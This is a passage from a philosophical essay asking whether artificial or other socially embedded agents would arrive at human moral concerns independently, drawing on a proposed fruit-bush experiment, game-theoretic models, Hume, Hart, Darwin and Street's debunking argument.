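To tell whether artificial agents copied human morals or arrived at them independently, researchers would need agents that have never encountered human text and a world in which human morals are the wrong rules. Suppose the agents live on fruit bushes. In one world, a bush produces more if the same agent keeps tending it, so driving that agent away leaves less fruit for everyone. In the other, a bush produces more each time a new agent takes it over, so everyone has less fruit if agents refuse to give up their bushes. The right rule in that second world would be "newcomer takes", which the Mexican spider may follow.

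Agents in both worlds would recognise one another, meet repeatedly and be able to punish anyone nearby at a small loss to themselves. The researchers would not mark any act as wrong or reward punishment. They would count how often an agent punishes someone whose act did not affect it. One set of agents would start untrained and learn only from reward. The other would be language models, which would read descriptions of the world in invented words so that they didn't recognise it as a story about theft.

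| Hypothesis | World where takers do damage | World where takers help |
|---|---|---|
| Language models repeat human morals | They punish takers | They still punish takers |
| Social life produces the concern in agents without text | They punish takers | They leave takers alone, or punish those who cling to a bush |
| Social life is not enough | Agents without text rarely punish anyone except in their own interest | The same |

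The second world is the most informative part of the experiment. If language models punished takers there, their respect for possession would clearly come from something other than the problem they faced. If they dropped that respect once they saw the results, they would be doing more than repeating text they had learned. For agents not trained on text, comparing the worlds tests a conditional universal directly, because the researchers decide whether the condition holds rather than inferring it from an ethnography.

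The researchers would need several learning methods and many populations, each starting from scratch. Otherwise they would have another set of copies. They would also have to decide in advance how long to wait. Agents that learn only from reward might fail to punish takers because punishing has no advantage, or because they take too long to discover the advantage, as with the poisonous berry. A small reward for punishing would speed up learning considerably, but it would also supply the motive the researchers were looking for.

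## Would any socially embedded agent develop these concerns?

Until someone runs an experiment like the one with the fruit bushes, the claim that other social agents would share our moral concerns depends mostly on argument. The claim is about socially embedded agents, meaning any agents, human or not, whose results depend on repeated dealings with others. The argument has four premises:

- Socially embedded agents need to coordinate, deal with one another repeatedly and compete for resources.
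- These problems have only a few stable solutions.
- Evolution, learning or reasoning leads agents to those solutions.
- The agents then hold the solutions as moral concerns, and not only as useful policies.

Someone who accepts everything except the last premise can conclude only that such agents would behave as if they shared our concerns.

### The circumstances of justice

Hume, in *Of Justice*, argued that justice exists only because it is useful, and tested this by imagining situations in which it would have no use. Nobody would need rules about who owns what if nature gave everyone all they could want, or if people cared about strangers as much as about themselves. And if a shipwreck left too little food to keep everyone alive, Hume thought nobody could expect the survivors to respect property. Rules of property are useful between these extremes, where goods are scarce but not hopelessly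 so and people's generosity is limited. Philosophers call these conditions the circumstances of justice. Hume had written earlier, in *Of the Origin of Justice and Property*, that nature gave humans "numberless wants" and only "slender means" of satisfying them.

Hume also imagined rational creatures living among us who were too weak ever to resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought we should treat them gently out of humanity, but that we would owe them no justice and they could own nothing.

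The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave a longer list in *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). He denied that laws are necessarily moral, but he thought that any society whose members want to survive needs certain rules, which he called the "minimum content of natural law". He derived them from five facts about people. For each fact, the last column of the table, which is not Hart's, gives an agent for which it would not be true.

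| Condition | What it gives people a reason to have | An agent for which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability: people can easily injure and kill one another | Limits on violence | One that nobody can harm |
| Approximate equality: nobody can dominate the rest alone for long | Mutual restraint and compromise | One far stronger than all the others |
| Limited altruism: people are neither angels nor devils | Rules against harming others for gain | Copies that share a single goal |
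| Limited resources: food and shelter are scarce and take work | Some form of property, and promises | One with unlimited supplies |
| Limited understanding and strength of will: some people give in to short-term temptation | Penalties for breaking the rules | One that never miscalculates or gives in |

*Opening Hart's Concept of Law* (1986) calls these facts truisms about humans and the world. Hart accepted that they could have been otherwise, and gave the example of animals whose shells protect them from their own kind.

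On equality, he remarked that even the strongest man has to sleep. The economist Herbert Gintis, in a comment on the work of Curry and colleagues, argues that this fact played a role in human evolution. Once early humans had lethal weapons, any man could kill any other in his sleep, so a leader could no longer stay in charge by strength alone. Leaders had to persuade people, and groups could easily punish offenders.

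### Agents that are stronger, safer or more numerous

An agent much stronger than the rest may not need their goodwill. In the farmers' game, each farmer gets 3 a year if both help and 1 if neither does, and a farmer who refuses while the other helps gets 5. Suppose one refusal ends all help between them for good, but one farmer is strong enough to secure d a year without the other's help. If w is the chance of another harvest together, he does at least as well by helping when

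3/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + dw/(1 − w), which means w ≥ 2/(5 − d)

An ordinary farmer, for whom d is 1, has reason to help if w is at least 1/2. If d is 2, w must be at least 2/3. If d is 3, nothing short of certainty is enough. The strong farmer still faces coordination problems, such as avoiding collisions with other carts, but he can choose a side of the road and leave everyone else to adapt.

An agent that nobody can injure gains nothing from a general rule against violence, though its neighbours would want it to follow one. It may still want things that they control and can withhold, such as materials or information. Its dependence on others therefore matters more than whether they can hurt it.

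Copying changes several conditions at once. An agent with a spare copy has less to fear from an attack. Copies have no reason to quarrel if they all want the same outcome, but they still compete if each wants electricity for itself. Copying also makes it unclear what an equal share is. Suppose four agents divide a supply equally and one of them makes six copies of itself. If every copy counts, the original and its copies now receive 70% of the supply. The other three could insist on counting an agent and its copies as one, but a rule of equal shares doesn't specify which way of counting is right.

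Social agents deal with each other repeatedly by definition, so in that respect they face the same problems we do. The definition doesn't include scarcity, dependence or rough equality, so these have to be checked for each kind of agent.

### More than one stable solution

Even agents that meet all of Hart's conditions can live together in many stable ways, as the folk theorem shows for repeated games. The premise that there are few solutions is more plausible if it means few kinds of solution. Farmers who share a crowded canal may all need some rule for dividing the water, but dozens of different rules would work.

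*A Morality Evolutionary Game Theory Can Model* (Volkov, 2026) describes work by the philosopher Justin Bruner on an old example of this. Matthew and Luke are musicians who each prefer to play while the other is silent. If only one plays, he gets 4 and the other gets 3. If both play, Matthew gets 0 and Luke gets 1, because Luke minds the noise less.

They could take turns, which would give each of them 3.5 on average. The mathematician John Nash proposed a different solution, which multiplies what each party gains compared with having no agreement and makes the product as large as possible. If Matthew plays on a share x of the evenings, he averages 3 + x and Luke averages 4 − x. Compared with both playing, Matthew gains 3 + x and Luke gains 3 − x, so the product is

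(3 + x)(3 − x) = 9 − x²

This is largest when x is 0, which means Matthew never plays. In some versions of Bruner's model, this is also the outcome that populations are most likely to reach by copying whatever succeeds. Taking turns would be stable too, and most people would probably call it fairer. So a process that reliably leads to a solution may lead to one that benefits whoever suffers less from a quarrel.

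The philosopher David Wong, another commentator on the 60-society study, doubts that cooperation can settle such questions. He considers the concept too broad to show which forms of cooperation suit given conditions. He also thinks people can share values without there being a single correct way to rank them. Antigone, in Sophocles' play, has to choose between burying her brother and obeying the king who forbids it. Confucius said that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while the later Confucian Xunzi said that a son should follow what is right rather than his father. All of them value both family and public order. Wong calls his position pluralism and contrasts it with extreme relativism and strict universalism.

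Wong's view fits the ethnographic record, where family and group loyalty sometimes conflict. If he is right, an agent could recognise all seven concerns that Curry and colleagues list and still disagree with us whenever two of them conflict.

He also argues that morality has a second function, giving people ideals of character and of a worthwhile life. Confucians, for example, admire a ritual partly for how gracefully someone performs it. Curry and colleagues reply that people have many goals, and that only the cooperative ones are moral. This keeps their theory simple, but it comes close to making morality cooperative by definition.

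### How cultures converge

Despite this variety, distant societies develop similar practices. In *Subjective selection, super-attractors, and the origins of the cultural manifold*, the anthropologist Manvir Singh argues that people keep and refine practices they think serve their goals. Since people everywhere share many goals, their cultures converge on things like lullabies, hero stories and healing rituals, which he calls super-attractors. Moral rules might converge in the same way, since a rule against theft, for example, will appeal to almost anyone who owns something.

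A practice can spread because it seems to work even if it doesn't, as when a healing ritual becomes common without curing anybody. If people choose rules the same way, a rule's popularity shows that many people thought it would help them, but not that it solves a problem of cooperation. Agents with different goals would also presumably converge on different practices.

*Moral progress as a counter-attractor* (2026), one of 27 commentaries on Singh's article, accepts that his model accounts for convergence but argues that it leaves out moral progress. Over the past few centuries, many societies have extended moral status to people they used to exclude and have given up cruel punishments. The commentary attributes these changes to empathy, reflection and supportive institutions, and considers them departures from narrow self-interest.

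These changes have at least two other explanations. Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, argues that liberal values spread because many people gain from them, and because prosperous societies suppress violence and make it easier to empathise with others. Sterelny and Fraser (2017), in *Evolution and Moral Realism*, suggest that public executions disappeared partly because people accepted a maxim against cruelty, and that they accepted it because it is true.

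Singh could answer the commentary by counting the wish not to see suffering as one of people's goals, which ending public torture would serve. But if every kind of sympathy counts as a goal, almost no change could be evidence against his account. Concern for those who cannot repay or retaliate, such as farm animals, is harder for any account based on usefulness to explain.

### Who finds the solution

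Sterelny and Fraser describe three ways in which people come to hold norms that support cooperation. We respond emotionally to other people's pleasure or distress, which draws our attention to sharing and harm. In mixed societies, people can see how neighbours with different norms fare. Groups whose norms keep the peace also tend to do better than groups with destructive internal conflict.

An agent that felt nothing at another's distress could still learn from the experience of neighbouring communities or from competition between groups. But if its community were the only one of its kind, it would have no neighbours or rivals to learn from. Reasoning alone might not help much either, because an agent can know that two conventions are both stable without knowing which one the others will follow.

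Even among people, these processes go wrong. Sterelny and Fraser point out that people gain by following local norms whether or not those norms help anyone cooperate. If a community forbids social contact between men and women, for example, a man who ignores the rule will seem strange and unpredictable.

Cofnas thinks most accounts of how norms spread exaggerate individual choice. Drawing on Boehm's work on foragers, he argues that majority coalitions controlled early human bands and imposed rules by force, aiming at the common good. In general, though, he thinks the norms that prevail depend largely on the balance of power between factions. He expects only a few general norms, such as bans on indiscriminate violence within the group, to appear everywhere. Rules that frustrate many people's impulses are less stable because people resist them, but the argument that any socially embedded agent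 would develop these concerns needs a much tighter constraint than that.

### From policy to duty

Bloom points out that rats and dogs cooperate without any apparent notion of duty, which challenges the premise that agents will moralise whatever works. Cofnas raises a related difficulty about the incest taboo. A popular theory derives the taboo from the sexual aversion that many people feel towards those they grew up with. But people who are averse to something, such as eating oysters, don't usually want to forbid it to others, so a personal aversion doesn't by itself explain a taboo that applies to everyone.

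In 2018 the philosopher Kyle Stanford proposed an explanation for why people experience moral demands as external, binding on others as well as themselves. Suppose Ada shares food only because she enjoys it. She has no reason to mind that Ben never shares, so he can go on taking advantage of her. If she instead feels that everyone ought to share, she will avoid Ben and look for partners who agree with her. Treating generosity as a demand on everyone thus protects generous people from exploitation and helps them find one another.

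Curry and colleagues welcome this proposal because it treats the feeling of external duty as a tool for cooperation. The proposal shows how such a feeling could be useful, but Ada could get much of the same protection by sharing only with those who share, without thinking that Ben had done anything wrong.

Sterelny and Fraser give another reason why a policy might not be enough. People prefer partners who are honest as a matter of course to partners who keep checking whether honesty benefits them, and often the most reliable way to seem honest is to be honest. This favours people who feel bound by moral demands even when they would gain from ignoring them. The argument applies only if agents choose their partners and cannot simply inspect one another's motives, because an agent whose future conduct everyone could verify would not need a conscience to reassure them.

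### Can a model contain a moral motive?

Some philosophers doubt that game theory can address moral motives at all. J. McKenzie Alexander argued that models of evolving strategies show agents acting as if they were punishing wrongdoers, but cannot explain why people really punish. Volkov illustrates the objection with a world of zombies who remind themselves each morning that sharing equally and punishing cheats will benefit them, then do both. A standard model fits these zombies as well as it fits us, although they have no morality.

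Volkov responds by choosing a definition of morality that a model can represent. He adopts emotionism, the view that moral concepts are essentially tied to emotions. Psychologists often describe an emotion by what triggers it and what it inclines people to do, and a programmer can specify both.

His example is a simulation of anger in a network of 200 agents. Each pair plays a prisoner's dilemma. Both get 3 points if they cooperate and 2 if neither does, but if only one cheats, the cheat gets 4 and the other gets 1. When someone cheats an agent capable of anger, the victim loses points for distress and may punish the cheat. In one version, punishment takes 2 points from the cheat and 0.5 from the punisher, who also gets satisfaction worth 2. If q is the chance of punishment, an agent that cheats a cooperator can expect 4 − 2q points, so cheating earns less than cooperating once q exceeds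 1/2.

In this version, cooperators with and without anger coexisted. In another version, with less distress and satisfaction, some agents capable of anger kept cheating. Volkov still counts these cheaters as moral because he defines morality as having the motive, whether or not the agent acts on it.

The simulation assumes that punishers gain more from revenge than they lose, so it is less surprising that anger survives. Volkov calls the simulation "woefully bad" as a serious model of anger and offers it only to show that such a model is possible, which it does. But his agents get angry only when someone cheats them. A bystander's condemnation, which is much closer to a moral judgement, would need another mechanism.

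The last of the four premises has the least support. There are plausible reasons why humans moralise their policies, but most depend on the fact that we cannot read one another's minds.

### No kin, no lasting body and perfect records

We can test the seven values that Curry and colleagues derive from cooperation on agents quite unlike us. Suppose a group of computer programs shares a limited supply of electricity, and each can do more with help from the others. None has relatives. A damaged program restarts from a stored backup, and only one version of each runs at a time. All can consult a complete and accurate record of everyone's past conduct.

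| Value | Condition behind it | Does the condition hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Others share one's genes, or something that plays the same role | No |
| Group loyalty | Members gain by acting together, and more than one plan would work | Yes |
| Reciprocity | The same parties meet again and can recognise one another | Yes, if the record follows a program after a restart |
| Bravery | Fights are dangerous and strength is hard to judge | Mostly not |
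| Deference | One party is clearly stronger, and a fight would cost the weaker one something | Sometimes |
| Fairness | The parties can divide the supply, and none can take it all | Yes |
| Property | Fighting over what another holds risks more than the thing is worth | Not without help from the record |

Backups make injuries easy to repair, so the "owner keeps" rule for property from the hawk–dove game would no longer be stable. If the resource is worth 2 and an injury subtracts only 0.5, a newcomer that fights the owner averages (2 − 0.5)/2 = 0.75, while one that gives way gets nothing.

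The record can restore respect for possession. If the others see that a newcomer has fought and withdraw help worth more than 0.75, the newcomer no longer gains by fighting. Respect for property would then survive among these programs as a form of reciprocity, and would disappear if they stopped needing one another's help.

Reciprocity would also take a different form. The record shows that a program failed to help, but may not show whether it was unable or unwilling, so explanations and forgiveness would still be useful. Fairness would remain a concern but might not lead to equal shares, because a program that loses nothing by pausing could hold out for most of the electricity.

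A program has little use for bravery if it can restore anything it risks. It might risk its stored electricity to protect the group, and the others might admire that, but they would hardly need displays of strength if they could already see from the record who was stronger.

These programs would have reasons to share some of our concerns but not all, so the concerns are conditional universals. The concerns they had reason to share would change with their circumstances. For example, if some of the programs came from the same original and wanted the same things, a concern resembling family loyalty could return.

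The record also reduces the need for moral feeling. Ada needed to think Ben was doing wrong partly because this kept her away from people like him, but a program can identify such people by checking the record.

### Who counts as a member

Suppose the programs' electricity comes from a dam, and filling it takes water from a village downstream. The programs could be loyal to one another, return every favour and divide the power fairly while the village's fields dried out. The seven values would not require them to consider the villagers. They would have a reason to consider them if the villagers could damage the dam or offer something the programs wanted.

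Hume's weak creatures are in the same position, and he knew of a real case. He wrote that Europeans' superior power had tempted them to throw off all restraints of justice in dealing with the native peoples of America. Hart likewise conceded that a society can survive without extending its basic protections to everyone in it, as slave-owning societies did. Such a society needs enough willing members to hold down the rest.

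Solutions to problems of cooperation apply only among those who already take part, and game-theoretic models take the set of players as given. Evidence that people judge distant wrongs less severely suggests that humans, too, often limit their moral concern to a narrow group. Hume relied on humanity, a form of sympathy, to protect those who could not demand justice. An agent could meet every condition for reciprocity and fairness without having any sympathy.

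### Darwin's bees and moral truth

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin wrote that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a moral sense once its intellect was nearly as developed as ours. But he did not expect its moral sense to match ours. He thought that if people grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would consider it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters.

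A duty to kill one's brothers could recur on every planet with bee-like animals, and this would not make it right for us to kill ours. By the same reasoning, if every social species condemned theft, that alone would not show that theft is wrong.

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) uses similar cases to challenge realism, the view that some things are good or right whatever we think about them, even after reflection. She imagines that we had evolved more like lions, whose males often kill cubs they did not father. Our considered values would presumably be very different. If natural selection has shaped our values this heavily, realists have to explain how its influence relates to the moral truth.

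Street argues that if evolution's influence on our values bears no relation to independent moral truths, we are like someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer the boat. We might have arrived at the truth, but only by extraordinary luck. Reflection would not help, because we can only test our values against other values with the same history.

Realists may instead claim that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise moral truths. Street offers a simpler explanation, which is that people who thought they had a reason to repay helpers did repay them, and so left more descendants. The judgement worked like the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface, and it would have worked equally well if it were false.

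Cofnas thinks Street claims too much for these explanations. He argues that at best they show how our values could have evolved, not how they did. He nevertheless rejects moral realism, because he sees no need to add moral facts if a natural explanation is available.

Sterelny and Fraser reply that moral facts need not be anything beyond facts about cooperation. They propose that moral truths are maxims in the best available sets of norms, those that would produce a great deal of cooperation and distribute the gains fairly enough to keep it stable. There are objective facts about which norms do this, and selection for cooperation could favour people who noticed them. They compare moral thinking to ancient astronomy, which helped people navigate and predict the seasons despite badly mistaken ideas about the heavens. They expect many moral beliefs to be errors or to serve elites, and they don't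 think there is one best set of norms for all groups.

This answers the charge of coincidence fairly well, because we would expect creatures who depend on cooperation to learn something about it. But the answer relies on tying moral truth closely to what a particular kind of creature needs. If killing brothers kept a society of reflective bees stable and productive, "kill your brothers" could be a moral truth for them. The account also has trouble with the landowner who helps his tenant only every other year. Both have an incentive to continue the arrangement, so Sterelny and Fraser would need to show that a fairer one produces more cooperation, or explain why the tenant's smaller share is morally wrong anyway.

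Street can also ask why facts about cooperation, rather than facts about survival or pleasure, should be the moral ones. If the answer is that we care about cooperation, then moral truth depends on our attitudes, as she believes. If the answer doesn't depend on what we care about, Sterelny and Fraser have to explain how creatures with our history came to know it.
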